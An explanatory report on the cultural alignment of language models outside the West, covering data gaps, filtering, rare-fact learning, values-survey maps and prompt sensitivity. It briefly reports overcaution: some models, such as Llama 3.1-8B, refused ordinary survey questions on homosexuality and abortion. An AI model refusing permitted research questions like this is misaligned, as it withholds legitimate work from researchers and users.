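# Cultural alignment of AI in non-Western settings and the case for sustained work with local communities

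## What does it mean for an AI system to be culturally aligned?

Cultural alignment is the fit between an AI system's output and the values, practices and knowledge of the people it serves. Research on it has grown quickly as language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have spread to classrooms, clinics and farms in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Most of the text used to train these models came from rich, English-speaking countries.

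Shiksha Copilot, a website that drafts lesson plans for about 1,100 teachers in India, provides an example of poor cultural fit. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a study of eight deployed systems, includes an interview with one of its developers, who recalled a chapter on the components of food. The plan needed dishes that pupils commonly eat at home, so that the teacher could point out their vitamins and minerals, but the model often listed Caesar salad. Children in rural India do not know the dish, and the developer thought they would find the lesson harder to follow and might learn less from it.

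Salad was the wrong example for those children, even though it does contain vitamins and a fact-checker would have accepted it.

### How a language model is made

A language model takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the development of such a model into stages, and culture can influence the model at each one.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers spend weeks or months running the model over billions or trillions of examples gathered from across the internet. When it predicts badly, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another. The weights come to reflect the text, and common patterns influence them more than rare ones, so the model can link foods with vitamins without anyone writing a rule. If salads appear near the word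 "vitamin" far more often than the dishes of a village in Karnataka do, the model will tend to mention salads. The developer of Shiksha Copilot gave this explanation, which is plausible, though nobody can look up the cause of a single output.

After pretraining, developers train the model further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and developers adjust its weights to make the preferred kind more likely. The judges bring their own sense of what is polite, helpful or too blunt, and some of it ends up in the model.

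From then on the weights usually stay fixed. A company that builds a product on the model writes standing instructions for it and may attach documents, search tools and filters, and the user types a request. The instructions, documents and request make up the prompt. Changing the prompt can change the output a good deal, so a model's "default" is hard to define. Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands*, stress that a model has no single fixed answer, because its output shifts with the wording of a question and with the conversation so far. A default is best understood as the output a model tends to produce when nothing in the prompt points to a particular place. Xiao and colleagues also count product policies and safety filters as part of the default, since these determine which topics and languages a teacher can use.

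The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few school systems or charities can pay that, so most take a finished model, including whatever it learned in pretraining, and adapt it as best they can.

### Four things that "culture" covers

In *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) call culture a "complex and contested term" and decline to settle its definition. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024) surveyed 127 publications on language technology for *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* and found no shared understanding of the word. Both teams drew up long taxonomies, but for most purposes it is enough to distinguish values, everyday practices, factual local knowledge, and ways of teaching and speaking.

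Values are what people consider good, important or offensive. Researchers usually study them by asking a model questions from an international opinion poll, such as the World Values Survey, and comparing its answers with those of people in a given country.

Everyday practices are what people eat, wear, celebrate and do without thinking about it. Questions about them include what a typical breakfast is and whether it is appropriate to tip a driver in Japan. The Caesar salad example also falls into this category.

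Factual local knowledge is what a person learns about a place from school or from living and working there. Liu and colleagues include local farming knowledge and the name for a rotating tropical storm off the coast, which Americans call a hurricane and Koreans call a typhoon. The category's boundaries are not sharp. For example, Liu and colleagues also include the fact that tofu pudding is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north, which could equally count as a practice.

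Ways of teaching and speaking are the least obvious of the four. In Korea and Japan, a speaker can say something correct and still break a social norm by using the wrong level of politeness. In many places, people refuse requests indirectly to avoid confrontation. Xiao and colleagues interviewed 30 schoolteachers in South Africa, Taiwan and the United States, and they count as culture the curriculum, the teacher's philosophy of teaching, the languages that teacher and pupils use in class, and the norms of classroom communication.

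The separation matters because success in one of these is weak evidence of success in the others. A model whose poll answers match those of Kenyans may still fail questions about when to plant maize in western Kenya. Fluency misleads most easily, and Dev and colleagues warn that when a model converses smoothly in a local language but has only a shallow grasp of the culture, users can overestimate its competence and their own safety.

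Still, the four overlap in real cases. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an answer from ChatGPT about Captain James Cook and Hawai'i. According to the answer, Hawaiians at first welcomed Cook, tensions grew, and the visit ended with his death in 1779. It left out Cook's attempt to kidnap Kalaniʻōpuʻu, the ruling chief of the island of Hawai'i, and the venereal disease and tuberculosis that the crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians. A test of factual knowledge would find little wrong with that answer. The problem is its selection of facts, which reflects a view of what matters.

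Dev and colleagues also divide the task into three abilities. A system has to detect that a question depends on culture (one about a typical breakfast does, unlike one about the boiling point of water), then identify the relevant culture, and then answer well for that culture. The salad looks like a failure at the first step, because a request for a dish with vitamins in it reads like a question about nutrition, with no sign that the answer depends on where the pupils live.

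### Two ways to change what a model produces

Liu and colleagues divide methods of cultural adaptation into in-context and in-weight. In-context adaptation changes the model's input, such as instructions, worked examples, glossaries or documents. One common form is retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt so that the model can answer from them. In-weight adaptation changes the model itself by training it further on new data.

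Shiksha Copilot's developers addressed the salad example by writing prompts that explicitly asked for Indian examples. The food was then Indian, but not necessarily familiar in every region. Local education experts then divided the state of Karnataka into three regions (north, south and coast) that differ in dialect, cooking, climate, plants and animals. The system now generates several regional examples for every lesson plan and lets the teacher choose among them.

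For an in-weight remedy, the developers could instead collect lesson plans that teachers in Karnataka had written or corrected, and train the model on them until it tended to suggest a local dish when asked for a vitamin-rich one, without special instruction. Or they could ask those teachers to choose between pairs of plans and train the model on their choices. The developers did use further training for translation, because general translation software struggled with long lesson plans in Kannada, the main language of Karnataka. They trained an Indian language model on long academic paragraphs to translate the plans.

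Each approach has a weakness. An instruction in a prompt can only draw on what the model has already learned. Asking for "an Indian dish" works because people have written a great deal about Indian food. The same request for a community whose cooking nobody has described online will return little, so somebody has to supply the missing knowledge as documents for retrieval or as training data. Further training can add this knowledge, but suitable text is hard to collect in quantity. Liu and colleagues add that such training can make a model worse at general tasks, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The team must also decide whether to repeat the training when a better model comes out.

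Neither term describes how long the work goes on. A developer can write a prompt or train a model once and leave it unchanged, or revise it every school term with a group of teachers. One-off adaptation means fitting a model to a place once, by either method, with no planned local work afterwards. In sustained collaboration, local educators, domain experts (such as doctors or agricultural advisers) or community members help design, check and revise the system for as long as it is in use.

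### What "Global South" and "non-Western" include

Writers on this subject mostly describe the places they discuss as "the Global South" or "non-Western". Stanford HAI's *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* shows that use of "Global South" has risen steeply since the start of the 2020s in the publications of the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading venue for AI research.

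"Global South" usually means the countries that United Nations statisticians class as developing. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, defines this group as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia except Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania except Australia and New Zealand. The group is very mixed. The UN's *World Economic Situation and Prospects 2026* (2026) lists Taiwan and Singapore, which are both rich and technically advanced, as developing economies alongside Burundi and Nepal.

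Indigenous peoples in wealthy countries fall outside the term. Hawai'i is a US state, yet its public schools have been required since 1987 to teach Hawaiian culture and language. Hawaiian is critically endangered and is the language of instruction in 22 of those schools. The teachers Zhao and colleagues worked with in Hawai'i complained of much the same misrepresentation as teachers in poorer countries. In a separate survey, *I Would Never Trust Anything Western* (2025), 12 of 15 Hawaiian educators were willing to use AI tools designed specifically for Hawaiian-language schooling, and three were unsure. Māori communities are in a similar position because UNCTAD counts New Zealand as developed.

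"Non-Western" includes Japan and South Korea, and it describes Hawaiian and Māori culture better, but its boundary is also unclear in Latin America. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues include Colombia among their non-Western settings, but other writers might not.

Terms like "Global South" also face a political objection. *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?* examined how people in AI ethics use the term. Its interviewees defined it in several ways, some by geography and some by colonial history. The study found that the term lumps together countries with very different levels of power and technical development, and can suggest that people there are technologically illiterate and only ever receive AI from elsewhere. Many interviewees felt pressure to use it anyway because of how research funding works.

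To very different degrees, Karnataka, Taiwan and Hawai'i are all places where the people who wrote the training text and judged the answers lived somewhere else. They have this in common, rather than poverty or latitude. It is a reason to study them together, but a weak reason to apply a result from one to another. Zhao and colleagues caution that the specific harms and designs in their study come from a select group of educators on one island and may not generalise.

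### Three claims that need separate tests

Many researchers in this field argue for sustained work with local people. Liu and colleagues recommend treating cultural adaptation as an ongoing process rather than a one-time task. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues want developers and local experts to collaborate "as equal partners throughout the full lifecycle" of a system. The argument for this advice combines three claims, any of which could be true while the next is false.

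One claim is that models fit some people's values, practices, knowledge or ways of speaking markedly worse than others'. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's output with what local people say. The answer may differ across these four senses of culture, and it can go out of date, since later models may not share a failing found in a 2023 model.

Another claim is that one-off adaptation does not close the gap. To test this, researchers would take a model with a known gap, adapt it once and measure again, preferably twice, because an adaptation that works at first may become outdated when a curriculum or government policy changes. They would also have to decide what counts as closing the gap, which might mean matching what the same model does for an American user or just producing output that a local teacher can use. The Caesar salad example offers some support to both sides. Explicit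 requests in a prompt were enough to replace Western food with Indian food, a real success for a simple fix, but they did not settle which dishes to serve on the coast and which in the north.

The last claim is that sustained collaboration closes the gap, or at least does better than a single round. It is the hardest to test, because it requires comparing similar systems with and without continuing local involvement, and testimony from people who run such projects is no substitute for that comparison. It also does not follow from the other two claims. Some gaps may remain despite any amount of local effort. Xiao and colleagues describe cases, such as a language the model does not support, in which nothing a teacher does produces a usable result. General models may also improve fast enough to overtake the local work.

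The remedy may instead lie earlier, in how developers build the model. *The Culture Funnel* (2026), subtitled "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data", criticises existing methods for assuming that developers can add culture to a model after building it. *Aligning AI with Culture*, a news feature in Communications of the ACM, presents models built for a single culture, language or country as the way forward. Both proposals concern where a model's knowledge comes from, and neither guarantees continuing work with local people, since a team can build a model in Nairobi or São Paulo, release it and never consult a local teacher about it again.

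## What local knowledge is missing from the training data, and why?

Suppose cooks in a village in northern Karnataka make a dish rich in iron. Before a language model can suggest it in a lesson on nutrition, somebody has to write about it. The text must be on the web, where the programs that collect training data can find it, and it must pass the filters developers use to discard low-quality pages. The dish must then appear in the training data often enough for the model to learn it, and later training must not push the model towards a more familiar answer. Knowledge can be lost at each of these steps, though researchers have measured the losses much better at some than at others.

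### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Farmers, healers and cooks pass on much of what they know through talk and practice, so programs that automatically download web pages cannot collect it. Nobody knows how much of this knowledge there is, because counting it would require a record of it.

Deepak Varuvel Dennison, first author of the study of eight deployed systems, warns in Aeon's *Generative AI has access to a small slice of human knowledge* (2025) that AI trained on the digital record could entrench an existing imbalance, because the most popular models favour knowledge that is typically Western and institutional. The Guardian reprinted the essay as *What AI doesn't know* (2025). Many people now learn about the world mainly through these systems. Dennison cites a September 2025 study of ChatGPT in which around half of the queries sought practical guidance or information. That figure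 shows how much people rely on the system, but not how often they needed an answer that no website holds.

Recording people is only a partial remedy, because a text model cannot learn from an elder's recorded account until someone transcribes it. Speech recognition software could do this cheaply, but it has to be trained on hours of speech paired with transcripts, whereas a text model needs written pages. A language can therefore have a usable text model but no usable speech recognition. People who speak the language but don't write it then cannot use the AI, and what they know stays out of the training data.

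Even where a language has plenty of text, its written form may differ from what people say. Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation*, report that in most Indian languages everyday speech differs significantly from the formal variety used in education, and that training text is mostly formal. Words also vary between dialects. For example, the Kannada word for money is *duddu* in Bengaluru and *rokka* in Dharwad, in northern Karnataka. Madva and colleagues also complain that most models learn Indian languages from translations of English datasets, collected mainly in cities. Translating such a dataset into Kannada adds text but no information about life in a Karnataka village.

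### Languages with many speakers and few pages

Even written knowledge may exist only in a local library or a clinic's files, and how much reaches the web varies enormously by language. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) puts English at nearly half of all web addresses. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), which counts whole sites, gives English 49.5% in the same month, Spanish 6.0% and German 5.9%. The World Bank adds that languages spoken mainly in poorer countries have little content online, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

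Much of the text that developers train models on comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated summary of Common Crawl's statistics, reports languages' shares of the pages in an August 2026 crawl. Gujarati has about 65.5 million native speakers, roughly 0.8% of the world's population, but only 0.0127% of the pages, about a sixtieth of its share of people. Amharic has about 35 million native speakers and 0.0046% of the pages.

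Smaller languages do not appear in these statistics. The software Common Crawl uses to label pages can identify 160 of the world's almost 7,000 languages, so a page in any other language gets a wrong label or none.

Common Crawl acknowledges that its data contains too much English. In December 2024 it launched a project that invites speakers of other languages to submit web addresses. According to its *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025), 67 people had by then made 266 contributions, which added over 4,700 addresses. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but a single crawl holds billions.

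Developers can give a language a larger share of the training data than it has on the web. Communications of the ACM reports that BharatGen, an Indian government project, took 25% of its model's training data from Indian languages, which usually make up about 0.01% of the data in mainstream models.

### Text in a language is not text about a place

More text in a language does not guarantee more information about every place where people speak it. *Dataset Geography* (Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2021) tested this by linking the people, places and organisations named in a dataset to countries. In a collection of Swahili text, only about 17% of the names were linked to Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda, Rwanda or the Democratic Republic of Congo, where most Swahili speakers live. In the same project's collection of text in Dholuo, a language of Kenya, more than 80% were linked to Kenya.

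Coverage of English-speaking countries varies just as much. In Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, 80% of the names were linked to countries where English is widely spoken. Faisal and colleagues consider this good representation, though the figure combines all such countries, including India, Nigeria and the United States. They were more critical of two question sets built from Wikipedia articles, whose English portions contained almost no names from Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa. Across the four question sets they studied, a country's total economic output explained 51–56% of the variation in how often it came up, while its population explained 27–40%.

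Those are datasets for particular tasks. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compares American with British usage in six large collections of the bulk text used in pretraining. It uses 1,813 pairs of matching words and spellings, plus a broader score based on short phrases. By the broader score, 72–80% of the English was American. Schools, newspapers and courts in India and Nigeria inherited British conventions, so their writing shares the remaining 20–28% with writing from Britain. Spelling is only a rough guide to content, since a page about Lagos in American spelling would count as American.

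Other audits have similar but noisy results. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) traced image captions to countries. The United States had the largest share in four datasets, with 14–21% of the captions the researchers could place. In a fifth, Iceland had the largest share, at 10%, possibly because the dataset repeated a cluster of similar pages. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 audit of text, speech and video datasets in which South American material averaged less than 0.2%, with no sign of improvement.

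The widest survey, *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026), catalogued 13,462 records of datasets from research papers on language technology. Only 18.2% of the records gave clear evidence of which countries the data represented. Among those records, the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany accounted for 36.4% of all links to a country, while 39 of 197 countries had none. Nwatu and colleagues interpret the absence of links as a gap in documentation rather than proof that no data exist. In 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to compare, foreign institutions had produced most of the datasets about the country.

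### What filters remove

Raw web text is full of spam, menus and duplicates, so developers filter it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a popular method in which developers train a small model on Wikipedia and keep the web pages whose wording the model predicts well. The assumption is that good writing resembles an encyclopedia. A recipe in colloquial Kannada could score badly even if it contains knowledge that no encyclopedia has. The review cites earlier work in which similar filters, trained on Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit, favoured text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

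Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied the effect directly in *AboutMe*. They gathered 10.3 million self-descriptions by website creators, extracted where the creators came from and what they did, and ran the pages through ten filters. Some quality filters in effect selected by topic. Software meant only to detect English text missed English pages from some regions.

Not every filter has a strong geographical slant. *QuRating* (2024) found that filtering clearly affected which occupations remained in the data but affected geography less, with a mild preference for European websites when the filter judged writing style. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (October 2026) reported that multilingual filters derived from English ones did as well as filters built for many languages from the start, and introduced no bias towards English.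 However, the filters' scores shifted for languages absent from their training, so a developer who applied the same cut-off to every language could keep too much text in one and too little in another.

Developers can miss the damage a data filter does if they rely on Western-centred tests to check it. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 finding about models trained on captioned images. Keeping only the English captions harmed the models' cultural understanding and their performance for poorer groups, but raised their scores on Western-centred tests.

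Filtering probably loses less than the earlier steps do. Even a perfectly fair filter would leave Amharic at about one page in 22,000.

### Why models learn rare facts badly

A fact that survives the filters may still be too rare to learn. Suppose 10,000 documents in the training data mention both Dante and Florence, where he was born, but only ten mention a particular Karnataka poet together with her birthplace, a village. During pretraining, the model can see Dante's birthplace stated in many different wordings, which can lead to thousands of small adjustments to its weights. The Karnataka poet's birthplace can lead to only about ten, scattered among the adjustments for everything else on the web.

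Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how accuracy on trivia questions changes with the number of training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. BLOOM, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. These counts overstate how many documents contain the answer. When the researchers read a sample, only a third had enough information to answer the question, so ten documents about the village poet might include three that give her birthplace.

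Kandpal and colleagues found good evidence that a model's accuracy on a question depends on how many relevant documents are in its training data. When they deleted the relevant documents for some questions and retrained a model from scratch, accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many. Questions with few documents do not seem inherently harder, because people who answered a similar set with the relevant text in front of them were most accurate on those with the fewest documents. Collecting more web text of the same kind would help little, because the five collections the researchers compared largely agreed on which facts were common or rare.

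*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) offers an explanation based on models' limited capacity. Training reduces a model's average prediction error, so that capacity goes to whatever lowers the error most. The value of storing a fact is roughly the number of times it comes up multiplied by the error that storing it saves each time. If both birthplaces save the same error per mention, but Florence comes up a thousand times as often as the village, then Florence is worth a thousand times as much. Below some threshold, a rare fact is not worth storing.

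To test this, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained small models on the mixture. One model, with 410 million weights, memorised almost nothing while biographies made up 30% or less of the text. At 40%, its accuracy jumped to 80%. Longer training did not help much. With biographies at 20%, the model still recalled almost none of them after seeing each one about 200 times. The threshold falls as models grow, so these percentages do not apply to commercial systems, which are far larger. But they suggest that a small regional model might learn nothing from a modest collection of local documents mixed into a much larger body of web text.

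Two remedies worked in these experiments: adding more compact versions of the facts to the data, and training on a random subset of the facts so that each one appeared more often. Applying the second remedy to local knowledge means leaving some of it out.

In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion weights to answer questions about rare facts well. But in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues found that leading models of 2025 already stored most of the rare facts they tested. They showed each model the Wikipedia passage leading up to each of 2,150 facts, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about what came next. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reproduced 95–98% of the facts.

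The models did worse when the question came without the passage. Gemini 3 Pro could recall 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. Letting it reason before answering added 20 percentage points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones. So for anything with a Wikipedia page, the main difficulty is now recall. Calderon and colleagues caution that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts and that their results may not hold elsewhere. The test left out anything without a page, such as a village dish. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still lists rare cultural knowledge among the persistent failures.

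### Feedback from elsewhere

A model that has learned about the dish may still not suggest it, because the people whose feedback shapes its later training may never have heard of the dish and may well prefer the salad.

Public feedback data come from a narrow group. Nayeem and Rafiei examined 21 public datasets for this later stage of training and found American forms in 76% of cases overall and 81% in the datasets that record preferences and safety judgements. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) sampled 600 chats from a 2023 collection gathered largely through Arena, a website where visitors compare models' answers and vote for the better one. English made up 76.3% of the sample, compared with an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian appeared once each. A developer who tunes a model to win such votes learns almost nothing about whether its answers suit someone in Patna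 or Jakarta.

It is less clear whether this feedback suppresses local knowledge. Madva and colleagues name lopsided feedback as one reason models flatten different worldviews into one, and Calderon and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that later training can interfere with what a model learned in pretraining. Neither study checked whether a model's knowledge of a particular local fact changed during the process. A direct test would be to ask a model about the same local facts before and after feedback, which outside researchers can do only if the developer releases both versions.

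### What developers do not publish

Nayeem and Rafiei list English at about 93% of the training data for GPT-3, 90% for Llama 2 and nearly 90% for Claude 2. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, and *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that later proprietary models were released without comparable disclosures.

Outsiders therefore cannot say what share of a leading model's training text is in Amharic, how much of it concerns Ethiopia, which filters the developer used or where the judges live. They also cannot check the 0.01% figure for Indian languages. Developers may have bought, translated or generated text that no public crawl contains, so languages' shares of web text describe the raw material better than the final training mixture.

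This secrecy also makes it hard to choose a remedy. When a model fails to mention the village dish, an outsider can use the sentence-completion test to see whether the model has stored a published description. If it has, a better prompt may be enough. If it has not, the outsider usually cannot tell whether a filter removed the description or it appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to learn it. If nobody has ever written a description, someone will have to ask the cooks.

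## Whose values and ways of writing do language models express?

Training text and human feedback come disproportionately from a few places, so a model's output may reflect those places' ideas of what is right, polite or normal. Developers publish too little for outsiders to trace this from the data, so researchers study the output instead. Some ask a model opinion-poll questions, while others have people write with a model's help and look at how their writing changes.

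### Placing a model on a map of values

Most of the poll questions come from the World Values Survey, which has measured social, political and religious values in many countries since the 1980s. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used such data to plot each country as a point on a map. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, gender equality, political participation and quality of life. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, obedience to authority and conventional family norms, to secular-rational values.

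Answers to ten questions determine a country's position. Five mainly affect its position on the horizontal axis: how happy people are, whether they trust others, whether they would sign a petition, whether homosexuality is ever justifiable, and which national goals they put first. The other five mainly affect its position on the vertical axis: how important God is in their lives, whether abortion is ever justifiable, how proud they are of their nationality, whether more respect for authority would be good, and whether children should learn independence and determination rather than obedience and religious faith.

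To draw the map, researchers first put the questions on a common scale by subtracting each question's average answer and dividing by its standard deviation. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, then finds two weighted sums of the answers that together capture the most variation between people. These sums are the axes, and a country's coordinates are its respondents' average scores. To add a language model, researchers ask it the same ten questions and process its answers the same way. The straight-line distance between two points shows how far apart the answers are. For example, a country 2 units to the left of a model and 1.5 below it is 2.5 units away.

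### What OpenAI's earlier models answered

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) used this method on OpenAI's models in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. The version published in September 2024 compares five models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (May 2024), with 107 countries and territories. Each question came with the instruction "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question". For every model except GPT-3, the researchers also tried nine rewordings, such as "typical person" and "world citizen", and averaged the results.

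All five models leaned towards self-expression, and none answered like an average person. The countries closest to them were mostly in Protestant Europe and the English-speaking world. GPT-4o's point was 0.20 units from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's, and Libya and Ghana were almost as far away. The models differed from one another on the vertical axis, with no trend over time.

Tao and colleagues then instructed the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, this cut the average distance by about a third, from 2.42 units to 1.57, and improved the fit for 71% of countries. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43 and Taiwan's from 2.40 to 3.94.

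The study suggested that the Western lean may come from English prompts, skewed training text, or the values of an American development team, but its design could not separate these causes. The map is also coarse, since its two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

All five models are now old. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise with twelve models in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026). The twelve included Claude Sonnet 4.6, three Chinese Qwen models, and AceGPT, whose developers had trained it further on Arabic text. Two models, including AceGPT, could not be placed on the map because they each refused to answer at least one of the ten questions. The other ten all fell on the self-expression side. The average country has a horizontal coordinate of about 0.4 on this version of the map, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored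 1.28, the Qwen models between 1.81 and 3.38, and GPT-4o 3.66.

Most of those twelve were small or already dated. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested stronger models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) against surveys from 40 countries. They asked each model to estimate what share of a population would choose each answer, instead of having it play one average person. They also scored the map differently, with the average country only 0.40 units from the centre, so their distances are not comparable with those of Tao and colleagues.

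When the question mentioned no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's surveyed position. Placing every country at the centre of the map would have been more accurate. Naming the country cut the distance to 0.15–0.24, a reduction of 61–71%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o in the earlier study. The new way of asking may explain some of the improvement, but recent models can evidently reproduce national opinion fairly well when told which country to describe.

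Even when the country was named, every model but Gemini placed countries too far towards self-expression. The placements of Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five least accurate, while Iran's was the most accurate. Daryani and colleagues point out that most of these Asian countries have official languages with plenty of text online, so the amount of data alone may not explain how well a model represents a country.

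The answers are also out of date. When the question mentioned no year, Claude's answers on average best matched a survey seven years older than the country's latest, and Gemini's best matched one four and a half years older. Adding the year to the question hardly helped. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced between 45% and 68% of the movement. In six others, including India and Indonesia, values had reversed direction at some point, and the models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 attempts.

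Language models have become less likely to give different countries similar scores on value scales. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models placed countries close together near the middle of almost every scale. Daryani and colleagues tested four models on two axes and found significant bunching in only three of the eight cases.

The effect of a model's country of origin is less clear. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Western models consistently favour "Autonomy" and Chinese models "Harmony". *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT with China's ErnieBot and also reports distinct outlooks. These results are compatible with the Qwen models' position on the map, because a Chinese model can be less individualistic than an American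 one and still more individualistic than most of the people surveyed.

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) argue in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that a model that can communicate in many languages does not necessarily represent cultures appropriately. Tao and colleagues cite evidence from 14 countries and languages that asking a question in Korean, for example, is not an effective way to get answers that match Korean values.

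### How far the answers can be trusted

Someone who considers religion very important will usually say so whether that option comes first or last. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether five leading language models of the time were as consistent. They took 180 questions from international polls and, without changing the meaning, either reversed the order of the options or changed whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, so a change of format could move a model's answer further than a typical difference between countries.

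Leaving out a neutral option can create a preference where there was none. An earlier study made GPT-4o choose between saving people in one country or another, and reported that it valued lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues offered a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose the midpoint in every comparison among 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, a ranking of countries reappeared.

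The same team tested whether fit on a few value scales predicts fit on the others. With only a few scales, the prediction was little better than chance for both models and human populations. When the team prompted the models to answer as people from a given country, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. Using software to search for a better prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. Even then, another country's poll would generally be a better guide to Indian opinion than a model prompted to answer as an Indian.

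Some of this gap may come from the question format, since a model that must choose one option cannot match a national average that falls between two. Daryani and colleagues asked for percentages instead, which may be one reason their results look so much better.

Researchers have begun to use the Inglehart–Welzel map to steer models as well as test them. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of prompt-searching software to bring a model's point on the map closer to a chosen country's. If layout alone can move that point, such software may partly be exploiting quirks of the questionnaire.

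Nguyen and Ahmad measured the noise on the map itself. They wrote 30 versions of the instruction, which varied in wording and in tone (neutral, friendly or combative). Tone alone moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units, as far as the average gap that Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and a country. Another model hardly moved. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its original one in 25 of 29 rewordings. For each model and question, they then computed a ratio:

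noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the ratio exceeded 1. This is a serious problem for ranking models, because the questionnaire often cannot be used to distinguish them. It is less of a problem for claims about models in general. If all twelve gave the same Western answer to a question, the variation between them would be close to zero and the ratio would be high, even though they did share a Western leaning.

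Refusals distort the results further. Llama 3.1-8B refused in all 30 versions to answer whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect the cause is safety training, which teaches models to avoid contested subjects. Countries differ most on those subjects.

The human side of the comparison has its own weakness. In its 2023 round the World Values Survey interviewed 1,692 people in India, and the map reduces them to a single point. That point cannot show how the coast of Karnataka differs from the north of the state. An average may also describe nobody. If half a country rates the justifiability of abortion at 1 out of 10 and the other half at 9, a model that answers 5 matches the country perfectly and agrees with none of its people. Dev and colleagues complain that existing tests often reduce culture to isolated data points. Daryani and colleagues add that treating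 a society's values as fixed encourages the belief that its members share an unchanging nature. (Whether a model ought to match majority opinion in the first place is a separate question.)

Khan and colleagues do not regard such surveys as fundamentally invalid, and a noisy measurement can still support a broad result. One such result is the lean towards self-expression, which appeared in all five GPT models and in all ten that Nguyen and Ahmad could place. Friendly or combative instructions on average strengthened it. Naming a country also brings answers closer to that country's on average, and does so more reliably in recent models. The surveys do not support finer claims, such as that a model is "closest to Finland" or more secular than its predecessor, because a change of wording can produce differences of that size. Both Tao and colleagues and Nguyen and Ahmad asked their questions only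 in English, so the size of the lean in other languages remains uncertain.

### What happens when people write with a model

Few people ask a chatbot survey questions such as how important God is in its life, and Tao and colleagues caution that the answers may not predict what a model does in everyday use. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to everyday use by placing models on the map according to their responses to scenarios. Other researchers study the advice or prose that a model produces instead of placing it on the map.

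The language of a prompt can matter more for questions about mental health than it does in the surveys. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses to culturally anchored mental health attitudes* gave models the same information about a friend in English and in Chinese. In English, the models judged the friend's depression more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. Earlier research had found the same shift in people. The effect of naming a culture in the prompt seemed to depend on the model.

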